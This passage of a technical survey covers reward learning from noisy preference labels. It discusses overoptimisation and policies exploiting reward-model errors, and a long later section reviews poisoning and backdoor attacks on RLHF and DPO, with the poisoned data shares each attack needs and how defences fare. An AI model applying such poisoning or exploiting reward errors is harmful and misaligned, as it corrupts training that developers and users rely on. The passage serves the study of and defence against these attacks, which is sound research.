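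RIME, R3M and reliability weighting all compare each label with a model trained on the same labels. If the model has learned the annotators' bias, unbiased labels look like errors. Giving less weight to labels that disagree with the model can then remove the evidence that would have corrected the reward. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method stays near a biased solution if it starts there.

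## Optimising a policy against a reward model trained on wrong labels

The theory of corrupted rewards assumes an observed reward that is wrong in some fixed way. In preference learning, developers first fit the reward to noisy labels. This turns random labelling mistakes into fixed errors in the reward, which tend to be largest where there were few comparisons.

### How random flips become fixed errors

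Suppose that a bad response has a reward of −3 and annotators compare it with a plain answer whose reward is 0. Without label noise, annotators prefer the bad response 4.7% of the time. At a flip rate of 20%, this rises to 22.8% of the labels. With 300 labels, the learned reward will be close to −1.2, which is too high but still well below the plain answer's.

With only three labels, the chance that all of them favour the bad response is about 1 in 9,400 without flips and 1 in 84 with them. Unanimous labels set no upper limit on the learned reward, so the bad response can end up with a very high score. Over many responses these errors partly cancel, because some good responses are scored too low by similar amounts. But a policy trained for high scores favours the responses that were scored too high.

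A neural reward model also learns from similar pairs, which can correct an error of this kind. It can also spread the error if a few wrong labels on a rare style of answer raise the score of every answer in that style. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes the same sequence, in which reward models memorise wrong labels and policy optimisation then amplifies the errors. The policy can exploit these errors like those of the faulty verifiers, although nobody designed the trigger in this case.

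### From average error to policy loss

Suppose every response to a prompt has a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores all of them correctly except one, to which it gives a reward of 5. If the starting policy produces that response with probability 1 in 10,000, the average error under that policy is 0.0005, and a test on 1,000 sampled responses would miss the misjudged one about 90% of the time.

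The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies that response's probability by e^(5/β), then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 1, the factor is 148 and the probability rises to about 1.5%. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability rises to about 69%. If the response's true reward were −1 instead of 0, the average error would still be only 0.0006, but the policy with β = 0.5 would lose about 0.69 in true reward.

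*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound for this situation. It combines the reward model's squared error on its training distribution with a coverage factor C. A standard inequality gives a bound of this form:

error in the policy's expected reward ≤ √(C × mean squared error).

C is the average, over the training data, of the squared ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability in the training data. C is 1 if the two distributions are the same. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) measures coverage by the χ² divergence, which is C − 1. In the example, assuming that the training responses come from the starting policy, the mean squared error is 0.0025.

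| Policy | Probability of the misjudged response | C | Error in expected reward | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.01% | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Optimised, β = 1 | 1.5% | 3.1 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Optimised, β = 0.5 | 69% | 4,730 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

All three rows use the same reward model and differ only in C. In the last row, the bound is almost exact because the policy has put most of its probability where the error is.

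The policy also depends on the errors, so nobody can know in advance which responses the data should cover. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) considers a learner that simply maximises the learned reward, and its regret bound therefore uses the worst coverage over all the policies the learner might choose. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out that when rewards are bounded, the reward model's error is bounded too, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large.

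### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human annotators and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised GPT-3 policies against those models.

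They used two methods. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(a − b × d)
- PPO: d(a − b × log d).

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), so halving b doubles both the peak's distance and its height. Larger reward models had a smaller b. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels brought an improvement, but training four times as long on the same labels did not.

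In their experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to the initial policy, but at any given distance from the initial policy, the true reward was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The labels contained no noise, so overoptimisation does not require random flips. Some kinds of noise also do not cause it. Suppose that the learned reward equals the true reward plus an independent error, and that the true reward and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. Then the true reward rises by half a point on average for each additional point of learned reward, so optimisation never makes the policy worse. The true reward can fall only if the errors have a different distribution or depend on the response's quality.

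### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how the distribution of reward errors affects a policy trained with a KL penalty. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Extreme errors are then rare, but still common enough that the policy can exploit them while incurring only a small KL penalty.

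For example, suppose the starting policy produces responses with a reward error above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy that produces such responses with probability 10/t raises the average learned reward by about 10 or more. This requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 at t = 1,000 and only about 0.002 at t = 100,000. If the starting policy's probability were instead e^(−t), a light tail, the KL divergence would be close to 10 in both cases.

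Kwa and colleagues proved that when learned rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high learned reward and a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the starting one. The theorem does not show that training will find them. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets the true reward grow without limit.

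Errors that are independent of the true reward are harder to ensure than errors that are light-tailed. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on those within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre responses, so selecting strongly for learned reward returns the average true reward to its starting value. Label noise could produce a similar pattern if mediocre responses come in many rare styles with few comparisons each.

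Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. A search for high-scoring text found only sequences so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and the researchers did not vary the label noise. They think dependence between error and quality best explains the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured.

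### Reward models trained with 25% wrong labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with noise. They used a true reward model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion, and reversed 25% of the labels. They also trained ensembles of five reward models on the same labels, with different random starting weights in the scoring layer and a different order of the data. They combined the five scores in three ways:

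- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance.

If the five models give a response scores of 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 1, which still rewards a policy for producing it. The lowest score is 0. The variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the third score, the mean minus λ times the variance, is −1.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of reward models achieved a final true reward about 30% higher than single models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but the other two ways of combining them did not.

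With PPO, both of these conservative scores reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering performance. With a single reward model trained on the noisy labels, preventing overoptimisation required a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. Noise also made the five models disagree more from the start. During PPO training, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was optimised against their mean score, but about 20% when the score included a variance penalty.

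These gains probably depend on the models making different errors. All five learned from the same wrong labels, but where those labels were sparse, the models could generalise from them differently, and their disagreement exposed the error. If many labels had wrongly favoured the same feature, all five would probably have agreed on the wrong score. Random flips are therefore a favourable test for an ensemble.

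In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the effect of label noise on optimisation at a larger scale. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 comparisons. In the noisy version, they drew each label once from the Bradley-Terry model and kept it fixed. As a result, 33.6% of the labels contradicted the true ranking. They then applied best-of-n sampling to 8,192 responses per prompt, or reweighted those responses by the exponential rule used in KL-regularised training.

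Their theory predicts that the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. K should therefore grow only as fast as log M. Doubling the dataset justifies an increase of about 0.7. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by just 40%.

For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √log M explained 99% of the variation in peak gains when the labels were clean and 95% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, a line in log M fitted equally well. Aouad and colleagues suspect that gains with noisy labels follow the predicted curve only once the dataset is large enough for the noise to average out.

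The noise in this study is mild in one respect, because Bradley-Terry labels without added flips do not distort the rewards when data are plentiful. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the best n for each reward model. Their results therefore show the gain available to a developer who stops at the right point, and are less informative about the harm from optimising past it. They did not train any policies.

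### What accuracy leaves out

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy falls slowly as label noise increases. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 84.3% to 75.7%. But accuracy is weak evidence of how a policy trained on the reward model will behave, because the policy's responses change during training while the test pairs stay fixed.

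Reward models with the same accuracy can train different policies. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that the Bradley-Terry loss encourages extreme scores. A reward model computes a score by multiplying the network's final internal vector by a set of weights, so it can widen the gap between two responses' scores by making some vectors longer. These lengths become unreliable on unfamiliar responses. Hong, Lee and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the sum of the scores in each training batch close to zero.

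Hong and colleagues trained one policy against an ordinary reward model and another against a penalised one, and measured the true reward with a separate model. The true reward stagnated in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalised one. In a further experiment, the two reward models had almost the same overall accuracy on another benchmark (70.1% and 70.2%), but the policy trained with the penalised one gave much shorter responses, averaging 1,337 in length against 2,180. Its win rate after correcting for length was only slightly higher, at 9.0% against 8.4%. They did not add label noise, so it is unknown whether the penalty also limits the damage from wrong labels.

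Reward models also often fail to match answers to prompts that are nearly alike. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) paired prompts such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" with the same question about ROM. Reward models with 7 billion parameters picked the matching answer 54% of the time, compared with 83% for people. A policy trained on a more consistent reward model gave more useful answers.

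Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if it gives similar scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. As the variance of those scores shrinks, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. A less accurate reward model that separates the scores more widely can therefore raise the true reward faster.

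Random flips reduce this variance because they compress reward differences. At a flip rate of 20%, the variance of closely spaced rewards falls to about 36% of its value with clean labels. Developers often rescale rewards to a standard variance, but this does not correct for some differences being compressed more than others. Razin and colleagues did not study label noise, so this link is an inference from their theorem.

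### Does DPO escape the problem?

DPO's policy is, by construction, the best policy for its own implicit reward, so any error in that reward affects the policy directly, even though DPO trains no separate reward model and never searches for high-scoring responses. The loss also compares only the two responses in each pair, and does little to determine the probability of responses that appear in no pair.

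Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO and similar methods overoptimise too. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward, and the win rate followed the PPO curve of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with half the typical error of a quadratic fit. Correcting the training objective for response length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so a preference for long answers is not the whole explanation. The experiments did not vary label noise, but they remove the main reason to expect DPO to be immune.

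Changing the penalty helps more than removing the reward model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds to the KL penalty a χ² term that directly penalises the coverage factor C. If w is the factor by which a response's probability grows, a KL penalty alone makes log w proportional to the learned reward, up to a constant. The χ² term replaces log w with w + log w in this relation, so w can grow only about linearly with the reward. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the misjudged response would reach a probability of about 0.09% instead of 69%. The penalty limits a rare response just as strongly when its high score is correct.

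### Pessimism and fresh labels

Conservative ensembles are a practical form of pessimism, which learners in the offline bounds use to avoid relying on poorly covered options. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, too, a pessimistic learner only needs data that cover the policy it is compared with. To set the right amount of pessimism, however, the learner must know in advance an upper limit on how badly the reward model can fit the true reward, and a limit that always holds may be too loose to be useful.

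Pessimism can also help without further training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n sampling can fail to achieve the lowest possible regret, and that a method that accounts for the reward model's uncertainty does achieve it. No method can fully overcome poor coverage, because the starting policy must produce good responses often enough for the learner to find them. Quantilisation likewise gives up some observed reward for safety, but it does not require knowing where the reward model is uncertain.

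Labelling new responses from the optimised policy can correct the reward model's error. The starting policy produces the misjudged response once in 10,000 samples, so a dataset with 5,000 pairs for that one prompt would have a 37% chance of missing it. After optimisation with β = 0.5, the misjudged response makes up about seven of every ten samples. A few dozen new comparisons would then reveal the mistake even if 20% of the labels were flipped, because most labels would still be correct.

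Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their PPO curve to predict the benefit of retraining the reward model. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final true reward should rise by

b × d × log k.

Going from one stage to two therefore brings the same gain as going from two to four. This prediction, which the researchers did not test, assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add. Retraining also leaves a unchanged, so it would not recover what the policy loses to independent random errors in the scores.

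Labelling only the current policy's outputs may leave other gaps, because correcting the reward model changes the policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* therefore chooses responses for labelling from a distribution designed to cover the range of policies between the best one for the learned reward and the best one for the true reward. Since the true reward is unknown, the method needs a class of plausible rewards to define that range. It also needs labels that are right on average. If annotators also favour a response that the reward model overrates, new comparisons will confirm its high score.

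## Poisoning attacks on rewards and on preference data

Poisoning means deliberately altering training data or rewards to change what a model learns. Unlike biased annotators, an attacker can choose the direction in which to push the learned reward. The worst-case bounds cover such an attacker and limit the average harm. Attack studies instead examine how little corruption an attacker needs to achieve a particular goal, and whether the developer would notice.

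### The price of a target policy

Theorists usually give the attacker a target policy and look for the smallest change to the rewards that makes the learner adopt it. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that estimates rewards and transitions from a fixed dataset and then computes the best policy. The attacker can change any reward in the dataset but nothing else.

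Suppose a learner can stay in its room for a reward of 1 or move to the other room for a reward of 0, and each later reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Staying forever is worth 10, and moving once and then staying is worth 9, so the value gap is 1. The attacker can make the learner move at every step by lowering each reward for staying by slightly more than 0.5 and raising each reward for moving by the same amount.

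Ma and colleagues proved that such an attack exists for every target policy when there are finitely many states and actions and all of them appear in the data. The attack changes the rewards by an amount proportional to the value gap. If we measure this amount by the largest change to any single reward, it lies between (1 − γ)/2 and (1 + γ)/2 times the largest gap, where γ is the discount factor. In the two rooms, these limits are 0.05 and 0.95. The attack always works because the attacker may change every record a little, whereas the adversary in the α bounds may change only a few records, but by any amount.

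Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, reached a similar result for learners that maximise average reward per step. They showed that the attacker only has to make the target policy earn more than its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in one state. With ten states and four actions, that means comparing it with 30 policies instead of about a million. How much the attacker must change the rewards depends on how far the target policy's average reward is below its neighbours' before the attack. If the attacker changes the transitions instead of the rewards, there may be no attack that works.

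### Cheap and impossible attacks on online learners

An online learner keeps collecting rewards, so the attacker has to keep intervening. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker change each reward by at most Δ and proved two thresholds for Q-learning:

- If Δ is below (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state, the learner eventually finds the truly best policy.
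- If Δ is above (1 + γ)/2 times the largest advantage that any other action has over the target action, the attacker can force the target policy.

In the two rooms, the thresholds are again 0.05 and 0.95. The theorems don't settle what happens between them, although a change of just over 0.5 is enough in this example. With a discount factor of 0.99, the safe threshold falls to 0.005, so the guarantee covers very little when distant rewards count heavily. Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions.

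Watching the learner also helps the attacker. An attack that ignores the learner's progress may need exponentially many steps in the number of states. If the attacker sees the learner's current estimates and targets only a few states, the number of steps is polynomial, but the changes to the rewards must be larger.

Another way to limit the attacker is to cap the total corruption over T episodes. The attack that needs the least corruption leaves the rewards of the target actions alone and lowers the rewards of all other actions, so the attacker changes rewards only when the learner departs from the target. A learner whose regret grows as √T departs from it on the order of √T times, or about a thousand times in a million episodes if we ignore constants. Attacking a learner that settles quickly therefore takes little corruption. This is consistent with the √T limit on the corruption budget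 that He and colleagues proved for linear bandits.

Sometimes this approach cannot work. Suppose that each reward is a single feature's value times a weight of 0.8. Option A has a feature value of 1 and earns 0.8, while option B has a value of 0.5 and earns 0.4. An attacker wants the learner to choose B. The many uncorrupted rewards the learner observes from B imply a weight of 0.8, which predicts a reward of 0.8 for A, so the learner keeps returning to A and the attacker has to keep corrupting rewards. If A had a second feature that B lacked, the attacker could make that feature look harmful and succeed with little corruption.

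*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into an exact test for linear MDPs. An attack whose cost grows more slowly than T exists if and only if some set of reward weights, within a size limit, makes the target actions strictly best without changing the rewards of those actions. Solving a convex optimisation problem shows whether such weights exist. If they do not, the environment protects even a standard algorithm with no special defences. In deep reinforcement learning experiments, which used linear features learned for each environment, the test distinguished vulnerable cases from robust ones. However, the theorem covers only the linear approximation, so it gives no guarantee for the original environment.

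Attackers in these proofs usually know the environment, but they may not need to. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack that starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learner, yet provably does nearly as well as one with full knowledge of both. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) made several standard algorithms learn poor policies by corrupting rewards on a small fraction of training steps, without knowing the algorithm or the environment's dynamics.

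### Forcing a policy through comparisons

An attacker who poisons preference data has to act only once, because the reward model then keeps giving false scores throughout training. But the attacker can't react to what the policy does.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, bound the number of pairs that an attacker must add to a clean dataset to force a chosen policy. Their attacker knows the environment and can write a pair with any desired difference in features. As with rewards, the cost depends on how strongly the clean data oppose the target. For RLHF with a KL penalty and single-step responses, one of their upper bounds is about

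3.6 × (λw² + 2nw),

where n is the number of clean pairs, w is the length of the reward-weight vector that makes the target policy best, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With w = 1 and a big dataset, the bound allows for about seven poisoned pairs per clean pair. Experimental attacks succeed with a few per cent. The bound is an upper limit and may be loose, and it also concerns control of the whole policy, whereas the experiments change one kind of behaviour.

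For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with the squared distance between the target and starting policies' parameters. They conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves further away. But the bound subtracts the number of clean pairs. With λ = 1 and a distance of 10, it is zero or negative once the dataset has about 360 clean pairs, so it gives no guarantee for preference datasets of the usual size.

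### Backdoors in the reward model and in the policy

A backdoor makes a model behave badly when its input contains a trigger and normally otherwise. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious annotator who plants a trigger in some prompts and labels the more harmful response as better. They trained reward models based on Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the safer response higher.

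| Poisoned share of pairs | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 200 poisoned pairs were enough to make the reward model favour harmful responses on most triggered prompts. The final policy was harder to corrupt. For both model sizes, the backdoor appeared after PPO training only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, though 3% was enough if the attacker targeted one narrow topic or if PPO ran for two epochs instead of one.

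The attacker controls the labels but not the responses the policy produces during PPO. To learn the backdoor, the policy must produce harmful responses to triggered prompts and receive high enough scores for them. More poisoned data makes the reward model more confident and gives the policy more triggered prompts on which to discover the behaviour. The attack also assumes developers reuse the reward model's training prompts for PPO.

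*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that works without a trigger. The attacker adds preference pairs that favour answers mentioning a chosen company or group in a positive or negative light. These pairs made up 1% of one preference dataset and 4.6% of another. The poisoned reward models' accuracy on clean pairs stayed at about 72% and 73%, yet they scored the attacker's answers above the originally preferred ones 80% to 95% of the time, on average. After three rounds of training the policy on the highest-scoring of 32 samples, 18 of 24 attacks had succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attacks with a positive message, at least 95% of the policy's answers contained that message.

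Here too, the attacks' success depended on what the policy already produced. Every attack worked when, before this training, more than 5.3% of the policy's samples mentioned the target in the way the attacker intended. The attacker had made such mentions more common by also poisoning the examples for the earlier supervised stage.

The gap between learning a preference and acting on it also appears in training without a reward model. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained by DPO on data with 10% poisoned pairs learned to give the poisoned answers higher probability, but this carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

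### Chosen flips and random flips

Many of the errors in random label noise fall on pairs that matter little to an attacker. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the safety labels in a dataset to make a model write longer answers. When they selected the flips carefully, the poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 73.1% of prompts. With randomly selected flips, which also all favoured longer answers, the figure was 57.1%. The carefully selected flips lowered the reward model's accuracy on safety only from 69.9% to 69.0%, but they raised the policy's rate of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%. The random flips raised that rate more, to 13.7%.

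Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found a larger effect for DPO. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a poisoned Llama 2 model's answers from 1 to 5. With a trigger, the rating after five epochs was 3.42 for 0.5% selected flips and 3.43 for 4% random flips. Attacks without a trigger needed far more flips, though 25% selected flips still had about the same effect as 50% random ones.

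This attacker needs access to a model trained on the clean data to choose which pairs to flip. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for two other models, so pairs chosen using one model may not work on another. Poisoning also had more effect with more epochs and with a weaker KL penalty.

### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast the 0.5% of the data they needed to poison for DPO with the 4% or more that Rando and Tramèr needed for PPO. Most of this difference comes from choosing which labels to flip, since DPO also required 4% to 5% when the flips were random. Selection may matter less for PPO, because Rando and Tramèr's reward models were about as vulnerable when they poisoned random pairs as when they poisoned the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness. However, the two papers used different selection rules.

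*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison by testing both a fixed trigger and a backdoor that responds to a whole class of naturally worded inputs. The table shows how often the poisoned Gemma-2B model gave harmful answers. The test of the second backdoor used examples that were absent from the poisoned data.

| Backdoor and poisoned share | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
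| Fixed trigger, 1% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Fixed trigger, 10% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Class of inputs, 1% | 61.7% | 57.3% |
| Class of inputs, 10% | 76.0% | 69.2% |

PPO was slightly less affected in three of the four comparisons, but it was still vulnerable. At 1% poisoning, it gave harmful answers to about 23% of normal inputs. The fixed trigger raised that rate by about 40 points, at a fifth of the poisoning rate that Rando and Tramèr needed. Dutta and colleagues concentrated the poison on one kind of request and tested the attack on the same kind, which probably explains part of the difference. They also used smaller models. Rando and Tramèr's 5% figure is therefore specific to one setup and should not be read as a general safety threshold.

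*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models and found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the attack's effect, which is further evidence against a fixed threshold. Larger models were not always more resilient, and some backdoors responded to triggers that were not in the poisoned data.

### Average loss and behaviour on rare inputs

A developer who tested Rando and Tramèr's reward models on ordinary pairs would see about 74% accuracy at every level of poisoning. These pairs contain no triggers, so the test doesn't measure accuracy on inputs that do.

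This does not contradict the α bounds, which limit the policy's average loss over the prompts it faces. A backdoor that causes the largest possible loss, 1, on one prompt in 100,000 adds only 0.00001 to the average. When 0.5% of the data is corrupt, a bound proportional to α allows an average loss of about 0.005, even if every other factor is 1. To bound the loss on a group of prompts, we have to divide the bound on the average by the group's share of all prompts, so an average loss of at most 0.02 allows total failure on any group that makes up 2% of prompts or less.

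Applying the guarantee only to triggered prompts does not help. If the trigger is artificial, no prompts in the clean data contain it, so the coverage condition fails. If the trigger is a natural topic that makes up 0.5% of the data, an attacker with α = 0.5% can corrupt every label on that topic.

The attacks of Baumgärtner and colleagues are different because they changed the policy's answers to almost all prompts. Accuracy on clean pairs stayed intact because those pairs rarely contained the answers the attacker wanted, but optimisation then moved the policy towards those answers. In this case the average loss can be large because of poor coverage of responses, as with an overoptimised reward model.

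Some guarantees protect every input. Below the lower threshold of Zhang, Ma and colleagues, Q-learning finds the best action in every state, including rare ones, because the theorem applies only when each change to the reward is small. Flipping a preference label always reverses it completely, so the size of the change can't be limited in the same way. A limit on the number of flips still lets the attacker concentrate them all on similar inputs.

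### Do methods for random noise help?

The answer depends on whether honest labels are still in the majority among the inputs that the attacker targets. With a backdoor, they usually are not. Suppose that 90% of honest labels would favour the safe response to triggered prompts, but the attacker has reversed all the labels there, so that only 10% do. These prompts make up 1% of the data, and the learner uses robust DPO with a flip rate of 1%. The correction changes the estimated preference from 10% to

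(0.10 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.02) ≈ 9.2%,

which is slightly further from the truth. A constant correction can't undo a local reversal.

Methods that filter out high-loss labels might catch the poisoned pairs early in training, while the model still scores triggered prompts like ordinary ones. Once the model has learned the trigger, the poisoned labels have a low loss, so the filter keeps them. R3M's offsets have the same weakness. The trimmed likelihood of Mandal and colleagues can discard such labels if the reward is linear in features that do not include the trigger, but a neural network can learn the trigger as a new feature.

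Flips without a trigger leave more honest labels to learn from, but the attacker can place them where a filter can't detect them. Wang, Wu and colleagues preferred to flip pairs to which a clean reward model gave similar scores. As with the margin noise of Li and colleagues, a loss filter can't separate the wrong labels on such pairs from the correct ones. Each flip does little harm alone, but the effects add up because all the flips favour longer answers. A check for an unexpected link between labels and a feature such as length would be more likely to find them, if the developer knows which feature to check.

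The robot experiments with R3M and RIME support this pessimism, because both methods could fail when errors were concentrated on certain pairs. However, those errors did not serve an attacker's goal.

### Defences

Defences from backdoor research have also had limited success. Dutta and colleagues tried six of them on a small Llama model trained on data that was 10% poisoned. Without a defence, the model gave harmful answers to 75.8% of new inputs from the targeted class. Five defences left the rate above 70%. The sixth, which merges the model's weights with those of other models, reduced it to 53.2%, still far above the 18.2% for normal inputs. A language model that audited the training data did better the more information it had about the attack, but a developer would rarely have that information in advance.

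Changing how the data are collected and used may work better than searching for poisoned pairs. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that when a clean reward model chose among a poisoned policy's samples, it rarely selected the attacker's answers until most of the samples contained them. They recommend taking the reward model's data and the supervised examples from different sources, so that an attacker has to corrupt both. Using fresh prompts for PPO would remove the triggered prompts that Rando and Tramèr's attack relies on.

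Rando and Tramèr also suggest that one annotator write the prompt and another label it. If developers assign the labelling at random, an attacker who controls a share α of the annotators labels about that share of every topic and can no longer corrupt a whole topic. Such an attacker is close to the weaker adversary of Weng and colleagues, against whom better guarantees hold. Random assignment offers no protection if the attacker contributes pairs that are already labelled to a public dataset.

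Not all attacks depend on wrong labels. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on ten harmless preference pairs, presented as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals, weakened the safety training of both open and proprietary models. Checking for wrong labels would not catch this attack, so developers also have to test how the model behaves after training.

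## How often real preference labels are wrong

Auditors of real preference labels, unlike researchers who inject errors, have no record of which labels are wrong. They therefore compare each label with a second judgement, which may come from another annotator, a researcher or an AI model. This measures disagreement, from which they have to infer the error rate.

### Agreement rates

OpenAI reported agreement rates for summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and for general instructions in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's dialogue dataset, HH-RLHF. Anthropic did not select crowdworkers by the quality of their labels. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) and *Safe RLHF* (2023) also report agreement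 among crowdworkers. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 supplied the labels, and three people judged 400 pairs as a check.

| Data | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Two annotators | 72% |
| OpenAI summaries | Two researchers | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Two annotators who labelled the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Two annotators hired without a screening test | 77.3% |
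| HH-RLHF | A crowdworker and a researcher | About 63% |
| *AlpacaFarm* | One annotator and the majority of three others | 66% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Two crowdworkers giving one overall preference | 61.7% |
| *UltraFeedback* | GPT-4 and one person, with ties allowed | 59.7% |

Random answers would agree 50% of the time, or 33% in the last row, where a tie is a third possible answer. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the table isn't a ranking of the annotators.

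Gao and colleagues collected similar figures from earlier papers and concluded that 20% to 40% of preference pairs are "noisy", meaning that the label is wrong. But many of the figures measure how often two sources of labels disagree, and either source could be wrong. For example, their 26% for SHP, a dataset from online forums, is how often a reward model disagreed with the human labels.

Newer datasets report much higher agreement, partly because their developers discard disagreements. They measure agreement with weighted Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), κ for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality controls that included keeping only the three most similar of up to five ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89 after a similar selection and the removal of pairs on which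 even those three annotators disagreed strongly. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses all the annotations and reports a κ of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair.

Selection alone can produce high agreement. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two responses, at least three of them will always choose the same one. Keeping only three matching labels gives perfect agreement, even though the labels contain no information about which response is better.

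### From agreement to error

Suppose that one response in every pair is better, and that two annotators err independently at the same rate e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

(1 − e)² + e².

An agreement rate of 73% therefore implies an error rate of about 16%. For HH-RLHF, the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers implies an error rate of 24.5% for each group if both err equally often. If the researchers are always right, the crowdworkers' error rate is 37%.

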